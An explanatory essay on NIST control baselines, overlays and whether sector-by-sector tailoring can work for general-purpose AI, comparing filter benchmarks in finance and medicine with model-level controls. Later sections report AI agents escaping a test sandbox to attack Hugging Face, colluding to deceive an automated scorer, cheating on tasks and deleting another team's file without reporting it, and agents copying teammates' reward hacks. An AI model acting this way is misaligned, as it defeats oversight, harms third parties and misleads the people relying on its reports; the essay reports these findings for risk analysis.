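# Can sector-by-sector tailoring of risk controls work for general-purpose AI models?

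## How control baselines, tailoring and overlays work

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a stated risk to a computer system or to the people who depend on it. US federal agencies start with a standard set of controls, called a baseline, and then tailor it by removing, adding or adjusting controls until the set fits the system and its setting. A community, such as hospitals or power companies, can also make its tailoring decisions once and publish them as an overlay that every member can use.

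Standards bodies and industry groups are now writing similar documents for AI. Some are overlays, and others are profiles, which select risk-management outcomes and practices for a sector or use and need not specify controls. Both depend on someone being able to identify a system's sector or use, but a general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and is built into many products, so it may belong to a dozen sectors or uses at once. Whether sector-by-sector tailoring can work for such a model depends a good deal on how tailoring works in the field where it originated.

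The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the cybersecurity scheme in two volumes. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) catalogues the controls. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) contains the baselines and the rules for tailoring them. The law requires federal agencies to apply a minimum set of these controls, though national security systems follow separate rules. State governments and private companies may also use them. NIST last updated the catalogue in August 2025 and left the baselines unchanged.

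### What a control looks like

The catalogue holds hundreds of controls in 20 families, including access control, personnel security and incident response. AC-7, in the access control family, requires an agency to limit how many times in a row a user can enter a wrong password within a set period. The agency must also choose what happens at the limit, such as locking the account for a while, delaying the next attempt or alerting an administrator. NIST leaves the numbers blank for the agency to fill in. Automatic locks are usually temporary because, as NIST notes, a lockout can deny service to legitimate users.

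AC-1 requires an agency to write an access control policy and the procedures to carry it out, distribute them to the staff who need them, put a named official in charge and review the documents at set intervals. None of this involves software. Copying the controls does not count as writing a policy.

Many controls also have enhancements, which strengthen or extend them and carry a number in brackets. For example, AU-4 requires enough storage for audit records (logs of what happened on a system), and AU-4(1) adds a requirement to regularly transfer those records to another machine. An agency cannot adopt an enhancement without the control it extends.

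### From three ratings to one baseline

Before choosing a baseline, an agency rates the harm that would follow if its system lost confidentiality (the wrong people read the information), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (the right people cannot get at it). Each rating is low, moderate or high, which Lubell (2021), in *The Model Made Me Do It!*, glosses as limited, serious and catastrophic harm. The system as a whole then takes the highest of the three ratings, a rule known as the high-water mark:

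impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability), where low < moderate < high

Take an imaginary agency with a system that stores the results of drinking-water tests.

| Objective | What a failure would mean | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Draft results leak, with the names of people who own private wells | Moderate |
| Integrity | Someone alters a result and a town drinks contaminated water | High |
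| Availability | Staff wait a day or two for figures that go out once a month | Low |

One high rating is enough, so the agency starts from the high baseline even though its ratings average out to moderate. NIST doesn't average the ratings because the three objectives depend on one another, so a breach of one usually affects the others. For example, a thief who reads an administrator's password has breached confidentiality, and can then use the password to change the test results.

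Lubell notes that, with rare exceptions, the moderate baseline includes every control in the low one, and the high baseline includes every control in the moderate one. A separate privacy baseline applies at every impact level. Many controls in the catalogue belong to no baseline, and an agency applies them only if it chooses to add them.

### The six tailoring activities

The high baseline is written for a whole class of systems, so parts of it will fit the water-testing system badly. NIST lists six activities for adjusting the baseline.

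The agency first looks for controls that somebody else already operates. Its headquarters manages the guards and door locks at the data centre, screens new employees and keeps an incident-response team, so the owner of the water-testing system need not set these up. NIST calls these common controls, or inherited controls when describing the system that relies on them. Sharing them saves money and tends to make protection more uniform, but NIST warns that it can also create a single point of failure. Other controls are hybrid. For example, headquarters might write a template for contingency plans, which each system owner then completes. With hybrid controls, it may be unclear who is responsible for which part.

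The next step is scoping, in which the agency decides which controls apply and to which parts of the system. The water-testing system has no wireless network, so the agency drops AC-18, which covers wireless access. It applies audit controls to the servers that keep the logs and can leave them off the analysts' desktop machines. The agency may also go back to its three original ratings and, since it rated availability low, consider dropping a control that supports only availability. One example is CP-2(1), which requires the agency to coordinate its contingency plan with related plans and is not in the low baseline. NIST lists 39 such candidates for availability, ten for confidentiality and seven for integrity. Dropping them removes some of the controls that the high-water mark added. NIST allows this only if the original rating justifies the change, a risk assessment supports it, and the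 protection of security-relevant information, such as firewall settings, does not suffer.

Sometimes a control applies but the agency cannot use it. For example, AC-11 calls for a device lock, which blocks access to an unattended machine until the user logs on again. Suppose analysts at the laboratory must be able to read an instrument's display throughout a test. The agency could leave the screen unlocked and put the instrument in a room that only badge-holders can enter. The locked room is then a compensating control, a substitute that should give equivalent or comparable protection. The agency has to look for a substitute in the catalogue before devising its own, explain why the original control was impractical and how the substitute meets the need, and accept the remaining risk.

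The fourth activity is filling in the blanks in the controls. For AC-7, the agency might choose a limit of five failed logons in fifteen minutes, followed by a half-hour lock. These values become part of the control, and assessors test the system against the completed text. Two organisations can therefore both use AC-7 but have quite different protection, if one locks an account after five failed logons and the other after fifty. This is why NIST tells anyone who inherits a control to check its values.

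So far the agency has mostly trimmed and adapted controls, but it can also add them. Its greatest worry is a falsified result, which one dishonest employee with the right permissions could produce. It therefore adds AC-3(2), dual authorisation, for any change to a published result. This control requires two people to approve a sensitive action and is not in any of the baselines.

Finally, the agency adds the detail its engineers need to build the control. It might require the second approver to be a chemist who took no part in the test, and the database to refuse the change until both people have signed. NIST allows this detail as long as the agency doesn't change the control's original wording or intent.

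### Limits on what an agency can remove

An agency may weigh cost, schedule and performance when it tailors, which gives it reasons to want fewer controls. NIST restrains this mainly through fairly strict documentation requirements. Agencies may not remove controls arbitrarily, and they must be able to defend each decision by reference to their mission, a sound rationale and an explicit judgement about risk. They must also account for every control in the baseline they started from. If they have "tailored out" a control, NIST's phrase for removing it, they record the reason in the system security plan, the document that records the system's controls, and the responsible officials approve it along with the rest of the plan.

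An agency may not tailor out a control that it needs to comply with an applicable law, regulation or federal policy, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget can forbid the tailoring of particular controls. At the end of the process, the authorising official decides whether to accept the system's remaining risk and permit it to operate.

In the water-testing example, then, the plan should list AC-18 and CP-2(1) as removed and explain why. Inherited controls need a different check because they stay on the list but someone else carries them out. NIST expects the provider of an inherited control to make current assessment results available, and the system's owner and authorising official to decide whether the control protects their system well enough.

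### What the baselines take for granted

When NIST wrote its control baselines, it assumed that systems are general-purpose machines connected to networks, with many users, not all of whom are allowed to see everything. It assumed that information is fairly long-lived, lasting days or weeks. It also assumed that the organisation has the staff, money and infrastructure to put the controls in place. Federal departments generally do, but NIST concedes that towns, first responders and small businesses may not. Where one of these assumptions fails, some baseline controls may not apply, and the organisation can tailor the baseline accordingly.

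A second list matters more for safety, because it sets out circumstances that the baselines do not address:

- insiders who pose a threat
- advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who work their way into an organisation and stay there
- classified information
- information that needs special protection under a law, regulation or policy
- connections between systems in different security domains, such as a classified network and an open one

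An organisation in any of these circumstances probably needs additional controls. The omissions are easy to miss because "high baseline" sounds like the most protection available. An agency could implement every control in the high baseline and still do too little about a hostile employee or a foreign intelligence service, both ordinary worries for a government department. The water-testing agency adopted dual authorisation, which is not in the baseline, only because someone there thought about dishonest staff and searched the catalogue.

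### Overlays

An overlay lets a community tailor controls together, instead of thousands of organisations each repeating the work and making their own mistakes. Under NIST's definition, an overlay may be a complete set of controls, control enhancements and supporting information such as parameter values. Its writers can derive it by tailoring a baseline or develop it independently of the baselines. An overlay can add, change or remove controls, explain how a control applies to a particular technology, and set parameter values that the whole community can accept.

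A sector is only one possible basis for an overlay. NIST lists healthcare and finance, but also technologies (cloud computing, mobile devices), environments (space, the sea), types of mission and threat, and individual statutes. One system can easily fall under several of these, and NIST leaves it to overlay writers to advise on how to combine overlays and resolve conflicts. It discourages communities from producing widely different overlays on the same topic.

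The overlay for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power grids, illustrates what a community can contribute. None of the standard baselines includes AU-4(1), the transfer of audit records to another machine, because most office systems can store their own. Lubell recounts that the industrial overlay adds it to all three baselines, on the grounds that older industrial components typically lack the capacity to store or analyse such records. Spotting this need took knowledge of an obscure control, of how industrial equipment works and of the rules on keeping its data. Lubell thinks people who write overlays tend to have that combination, while people who tailor a baseline inside one organisation know their own system well but the catalogue less well.

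NIST intends overlays for groups of similar systems and expects each system's owner to tailor the controls further. It also suggests that an overlay's writers describe the kind of system, information and physical environment they had in mind, and include questions or a decision tree to help potential users decide whether the overlay applies. This is usually clear for a power station's control system.

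### One model in a hospital, a bank and a school

The answer is harder to give for general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and that companies often adapt for specialised uses. It distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

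Different organisations may handle different stages of the work. The developer collects and filters the training data, trains the model, refines its behaviour (for instance, by rewarding the answers that people prefer), and releases it. Someone then builds the model into a product, perhaps with a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies. The deployer puts the product to use in a particular setting, and someone then has to monitor and update it. A single company can do all of this, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations that want one will build on another company's model.

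Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all use the same model. Doctors ask it about drug doses, the bank's customers ask it about loans, and pupils use it as a tutor. The three have good reasons to want different controls, and tailoring is meant to accommodate such differences. For example, a doctor may need to know how much of a painkiller is lethal, so a filter that withholds the figure could harm patients, but the school would want that filter.

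Deployers can't apply some other controls themselves. None of the three can remove dangerous material from data the model has already been trained on, so if they want that control they can only inherit it from the developer. The developer, however, knows nothing about the ward or the classroom. Who can apply a control also depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers reach it over the internet, the developer can keep control of the model and change it later. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, a deployer can download them and run the model on its own machines. The deployer is then responsible for monitoring the model unless it arranges otherwise.

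NIST wrote its control catalogue to protect confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. It is now drafting overlays that apply the catalogue to AI systems, and a logon limit protects a chatbot as well as it protects a database. But if a doctor gets a confidently worded but wrong dose from a model, with no intruder involved and every server running normally, that failure does not fit neatly under any of the four goals.

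All three organisations would agree that someone should keep records of what people ask the model and what it answers, and review them for signs of harm or misuse. The hospital's security officer marks this control as inherited because the developer runs the model on its own servers. The bank assumes that the software company does it. The school has no security staff and uses the product as supplied. The developer expects its customers to monitor their own users, since a question about lethal doses means something different from a doctor than from a fourteen-year-old.

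Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, but together they may mean that nobody reads the records. Inside a federal agency, someone should catch the gap, because the provider of an inherited control owes its users assessment results and an authorising official has to be satisfied with them. The hospital, the bank and the school are not federal bodies, so NIST's rules do not bind them, and no single official signs for all three. If each of them thinks a control is someone else's responsibility, there may be nobody to notice the mistake.

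## The case for setting controls sector by sector

A hospital would want a model to give an answer about painkillers that a school would want it to withhold. Supporters of sector-by-sector controls use cases like this to argue that the harm an answer can do depends on who uses it and for what, and that the people who understand those uses best already work in the sector or regulate it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on large language models typically sets the application aside and examines, for instance, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

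The harm from an AI failure also varies by sector. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a model failure at a bank, where a customer might get a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, where power and water might be cut off. Failures at banks can do more harm than this example suggests, but a safeguard that is worth its cost at a water utility may well be a waste of money elsewhere.

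Even within one sector, whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who gives it. "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a fund that tracks the S&P 500, is small talk between friends, but a firm that answers it may have legal duties. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang et al., 2025) explains that US investment advisers may owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while brokers must act in the best interest of retail clients and meet a looser standard for institutional clients. A developer might reasonably let its model answer the question with a disclaimer, but a broker that deployed the model could break the rules by giving the same answer, even with the disclaimer.

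### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

The best-known defence of this view comes from two Princeton computer scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, are mainly concerned with misuse, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts about how someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks those facts, and a person who means harm can withhold them.
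3. Without them, the model can only answer everyone who makes that kind of request or refuse everyone.
4. Answering everyone lets misuse through, while refusing everyone blocks legitimate users.
5. Most defences against misuse therefore have to sit outside the model, where somebody can see the use.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may only tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't included in the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all. Biology raises the same difficulty, because most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Disinformation does too, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

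None of these cases involves a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, so better training would not fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on email scanners, lists of dangerous web addresses, and companies that host models and can review an account after the fact. A reviewer who can read hundreds of queries has much more evidence than a model judging one.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which a model should refuse to produce. They first put non-consensual intimate imagery in this group, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because it restricts legitimate users far less than a ban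 on emails would.

They also exclude from their argument cases where people rely on bad medical or legal advice, and say that studying models makes sense in those cases. A doctor at the hospital who gets a wrong dose from a model isn't misusing it, so the argument gives much less reason to look outside the model for a remedy.

Controls outside the model also need not be set by sector. An email scanner protects a bank and a school in much the same way, and the company hosting a model can review accounts from every sector at once. The need for context supports sector-specific controls only if the relevant facts tend to cluster by sector, which is plausible for drug doses and share tips but less so for phishing. The second step of the argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024, because an AI agent that writes the email and builds the page behind the link has both parts of the fraud in its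 context.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. The case for sector controls can hold even if he is right, because it requires only that people who know a sector would catch a good number of harms that general safeguards miss.

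### What general filters miss in finance

Researchers have tested this mostly on filters, also called guardrails, which are often small language models themselves and flag whatever they judge unsafe.

Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg ran four exercises in which staff from finance, security and AI engineering tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled each input by majority vote. Of 10,400 inputs, 5,898 were unsafe under a list of risks the team drew up for investment firms and their technology suppliers. The team then ran four general filters over the inputs: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. On default settings, the filters missed between 78% and 93% of the unsafe inputs.

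| Category of unsafe input | Missed by best filter | Missed by worst filter |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, or steering users to a trade or broker | 68% | 100% |
| Financial misconduct, such as market abuse or bribery | 57% | 84% |
| Confidential information | 86% | 99% |
| Personal information | 59% | 100% |
| Defamation | 88% | 98% |
| False premises | 84% | 96% |
| Off-topic requests | 87% | 94% |
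| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | 83% | 96% |
| Offensive language (46 inputs) | 57% | 85% |
| Discrimination (10 inputs) | 50% | 100% |
| "Headline risk": violence, drugs, self-harm and the like | 54% | 77% |

The scoring behind these figures was lenient, because it counted any flag as a catch even if the filter gave the wrong reason. Some of the misses hardly matter. General filters aren't meant to flag off-topic requests, which are unsafe only in the sense that an investment firm doesn't want its research tool handling them. The last row is a bigger problem for the sector-by-sector case. Developers build general filters to catch violence, drugs and self-harm, but the best one still missed over half, so the poor results are partly due to weak filters rather than a lack of sector tailoring.

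Gehrmann and colleagues tried to adapt each filter to the sector by adding their risk categories to its instructions. ShieldGemma improved the most, catching 35% of unsafe inputs instead of 10%, but it also flagged 33% of a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions. None of the other three filters caught more than 23% of the unsafe inputs.

Filters trained on a sector's rules work better than general ones. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a filter, using examples derived from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and tested it on 1,020 pairs of questions and answers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On questions, their filter scored 90 out of 100, against 52 for the best general filter and 79 for the best large general-purpose model. Its score fell to 68 on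 policy documents from sources that were not in its training data, then rose to 94 after further training on those documents. So a filter built for the whole sector still needed tailoring to the individual institution.

General filters vary widely in how well they catch finance violations, however. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters across eight domains, using test cases that language models had written to break specific published rules. IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% of the finance violations, while Microsoft's Azure filter caught none. Granite Guardian caught only 55% of the violations involving computer code. A buyer would have to test a filter on cases from the buyer's own sector to learn how well it works there.

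### What general filters miss in medicine

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters detect that a user is in a mental health crisis. They tested general filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA and a specialised one from Verily, a health technology company. They had language models write 1,800 messages in the style of real texts, with misspellings, slang and emojis. Half described a crisis and half dealt with routine matters such as appointments and test results. Two clinicians labelled all the messages.

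| Type of crisis | Missed by OpenAI's filter | Missed by NVIDIA's filter | Missed by Verily's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 90% | 49% | 5% |
| Psychosis | 79% | 32% | 4% |
| Eating disorders | 73% | 42% | 12% |
| Substance misuse | 65% | 9% | 6% |
| Abuse | 51% | 5% | 1% |
| Suicide | 33% | 24% | 6% |
| Self-harm | 30% | 16% | 6% |
| Violence towards others | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Any crisis | 58% | 24% | 1% |

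The pattern fits the argument for setting controls by sector. OpenAI's filter did best on violence, self-harm and suicide, which it has categories for, and worst on neglect and psychosis, which it has no categories for. In the results for particular crises, the general filters got credit for any flag, while Verily's had to identify the right type of crisis.

Verily paid for the study and employs most of its authors, and the test messages were artificial. Nelson and colleagues also tested the filters on 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset, mainly about suicide and self-harm. The two general filters missed only 9% and 12% of crises, while Verily's missed 2%. NVIDIA had trained its filter on some of that data. Even so, the general filters seem to work fairly well on the harms their makers designed them to catch.

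Sectors may also disagree about how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 describe a crisis. At the rates in the main test, Verily's filter would catch 198 of them and raise about 80 false alarms. OpenAI's would catch 84 and raise about ten. NVIDIA's would catch 152 and raise about 2,400. A clinic with nurses on duty might accept 80 false alarms to catch 114 more crisis messages than OpenAI's filter would, while a shop's chatbot has nobody to check them. The acceptable number of false alarms is like the blank in a NIST control that each organisation fills in for itself.

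Some general safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three general filters on 258 counselling transcripts. Llama Guard marked 28% of the transcripts as unsafe. In about nine-tenths of those cases, the reason was that it treats specialised advice as a hazard, although giving advice is a normal part of a counsellor's job. It also missed 66% of the therapist responses that human annotators judged harmful or inappropriate, and the other two filters missed over 90%.

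*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with 1,100 dangerous medical queries, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose, and 1,000 ordinary clinical questions. OpenAI's filter let 54% of the dangerous queries through but blocked almost no ordinary ones. Three other general filters stopped nearly all the dangerous queries but also blocked between 4% and 7% of the ordinary ones. These results suggest that general filters can recognise medical danger, but they don't establish how many blocked questions a hospital should tolerate.

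Filters of this kind also look for harmful text, but the worst errors in medicine are often omissions. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025), specialists judged the recommendations that AI systems gave on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Leaving out an urgent test adds no harmful text for a filter to detect, so catching the error requires someone who knows the test was needed. The high share of omissions is perhaps the best evidence in medicine for involving the sector.

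### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun to apply the sector approach to power, water, transport and other essential services. Its AI Risk Management Framework describes in general terms how organisations can manage AI risks, and in April 2026 NIST announced a critical infrastructure profile of the framework. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), is mainly for the operators of these services. The profile would point operators to risk-management practices to consider, then help them state their requirements in terms developers and suppliers can act on.

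Going by the note's examples, a water company buying a plant-monitoring system could require the supplier to harden it against deliberately misleading inputs and to watch for conditions in which no one has verified that it works. For a diagnostic assistant, the company could ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into the system. It could require that software for balancing loads across a network degrade gracefully when conditions worsen and alert a human supervisor.

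Requirements like these suit purpose-built systems better than general-purpose models. Sheh and Stanley mention a need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. Language models generally don't behave this way, and Kim and colleagues had to run each filter five times on every transcript because the verdicts sometimes changed. An operator could still put a general-purpose model behind a deterministic fail-safe, but only the fail-safe would then meet the requirement.

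The profile does not yet exist. The project's web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, invites operators, suppliers and others to join a "community of interest" that will comment on the work, but NIST does not appear to have released a draft as of early December 2026. The profile is also broader than a strict sector profile. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile will cover, and these have different regulators and fail in different ways.

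### Federal policy favours existing regulators

The White House favours the sector-by-sector approach, at least on who should write the rules. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this position developed. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out a high-level strategy. In December 2025, an executive order directed two presidential advisers to draft recommendations for a uniform federal framework, and the White House published the result on 20 March 2026.

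That document, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. Instead, as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), it calls for supporting "sector-specific AI applications" through industry-led standards and "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise". The stated reason for preferring sector regulators is therefore their expertise. The lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework is not binding and that it also warns against vague standards, open-ended liability and a patchwork of state rules.

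The appeal to expertise is partly sound, since a drug regulator knows more about doses than a new AI agency would. But the worry about a patchwork also applies to sector-by-sector regulation, because a developer that sells one model to hospitals, banks and schools could face three federal regulators with three sets of expectations, even if the states added no rules of their own. The recommendation also concerns applications, the products people build for a sector, and knowing a sector well does not give a regulator authority over the underlying model. The guidance that banks received in April 2026 is one test of how much existing rules can cover.

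### What deployers can do about a model they cannot change

The main objection is that a deployer such as a hospital can't retrain the model it buys, so making the hospital responsible for the controls may achieve little. Supporters reply that a deployer can still choose the model, restrict what it does, test it, supervise it and write conditions into the contract.

The choice of model alone can make a large difference. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested on dangerous medical queries, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to 63% for a small model adapted for medicine. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that adding filters or limiting access to data may be easier than modifying a supplier's model. They imagine a tool that gives quick overviews of companies. Its designers might allow questions about child labour, which a general filter could well block, and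 attach a disclaimer to the answers. They might also block attempts to extract inside information. Staff can review what the filters flag and suspend users who keep trying.

When a deployer can't alter a model and adds a filter instead, the filter works like what NIST calls a compensating control, and it can be a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of one general-purpose model, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96 to 1. The model had been steering people towards safe advice, whereas the filter blocked them.

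Adapting a model to a sector can also undo the developer's work. One medical version of that model gave unsafe answers to 61% of the dangerous queries, while another version did so for only 5%. A hospital that chose the first version because it was described as "medical" would have made things worse, unless it tested the model before using it.

Bloomberg could use trained attackers and annotators for its tests, but a school has no such staff. A sector body could run the tests once and publish the results for every school, just as it might publish an overlay. That would make up for much of what schools lack, but it would help less with contracts, because a single school has little leverage over a large developer. It also would not affect people outside the deployer's reach. Someone blocked by the hospital's filter can ask the same model the same question through another company's product.

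It is also unsettled which tasks belong to the deployer. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss how organisations should handle AI failures and attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. For now, a hospital that wants its supplier to report faults or give notice of changes to the model has to get that into the contract.

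## The case for setting controls on the model itself

A deployer that puts a filter in front of a model changes what its own users see, but not the model itself. The model has the same abilities from training in every product built on it, whether in a hospital, a bank or a school. Supporters of controls on the model itself argue that some serious risks come from these abilities and from tendencies such as cheating on hard tasks, which only the developer can find early or train out. One correction by the developer also reaches every customer at once, including a school with no security staff.

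The argument doesn't cover every risk, since whether a model should state a lethal dose still depends on who is asking. But some harm involves no deployer at all. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could have contained the agents, and rules for hospitals or banks that use AI would have made no difference.

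### Controls that only a developer can apply

A developer chooses what a model learns from, so it can leave out detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, or search for text that an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. The hospital receives the finished model and can filter the topics it thinks of, but not a secret phrase it doesn't know about. If it has the model's weights, it can train the model further, but this can undo the developer's safety work, as it did in one of the medical models that Li and colleagues tested.

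A deployer can and should test a model, but it usually starts after the model is on sale and with the developer's safeguards on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) arranged for the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models to be off, then tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models in the title solved it. A bank that tried the same test through the ordinary product would probably meet refusals, and would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Outsiders can run such tests, but they need the developer's help when the model is on the developer's servers.

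Testing before release also leaves more options open. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and Bengio and colleagues note that the companies added safeguards before release.

Protecting the weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without filters, monitoring or a contract. A hospital that uses the model over the internet never holds the weights, so even perfect security at the hospital would not protect them.

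A developer can also delay a model, release it to a few users first or withhold it. A hospital that refuses to buy a dangerous model protects its own patients, but everyone else can still get it. A hospital can't slow down a model's training either. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for getting the desired result.

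A developer that can apply a control may not want to, because delaying a release loses sales and gives rivals time to release a similar model.

### How much cheating depends on the model

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer. It gives the average rate of cheating for each of 20 models across the same 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

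| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Every model faced the same scenarios, so a difference this large is good evidence that the tendency to cheat comes from the model. It also makes the choice of model one of the most useful controls a deployer has. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate, because Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating.

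Small gaps mean much less, because the test can't reliably separate models that are a few points apart. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A buyer therefore can't tell which model is safest from the cheating figures alone. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

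A deployer can greatly reduce cheating by telling a model not to cheat, but this may not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with the prompt than without it. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test, which could be worse in a real deployment.

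These figures don't measure harm in a sector, which depends on how often an organisation uses the model, what it lets the model access and whether anyone catches the mistakes. Suppose a school uses the worst model in the table for 100 tasks a month, and a hospital uses the best one for 10,000. If the rates carried over, the school would have about 63 cases of cheating a month and the hospital about 80. The school's cases might be practice quizzes with badly checked answers, while the hospital's might be scans marked as reviewed that nobody had reviewed.

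The rates may not carry over, either. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the rest would score 4%, which would badly mislead a deployer whose work resembled that one scenario. Rates can also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The hospital decides whether its agents can see one another's work, so it controls part of this risk even though it can't retrain the model.

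### A profile written for developers

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to a technology instead of a sector. The profile, published by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, assigns most of the work to model developers. It is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models, including those that publish their weights and those that keep a model for internal use. Evaluators, regulators and companies that build products on these models can also use parts of it. Barrett and colleagues expect it to cost product builders little, because the most expensive steps generally don't apply to them.

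A developer that follows the profile sets limits on the risk it will accept. It lists the uses and misuses it can reasonably foresee, and considers whether the model could cause severe harm, for instance by making the same error in many high-stakes settings. It scales the model up in increments and tests it after each one. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. The developer considers the results when deciding whether to go ahead with each major stage of development or release, and tells product builders and others about the risks it has found.

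Developers that plan to publish a model's weights should first release the model in stages. Once the weights are published or leaked, the developer cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them.

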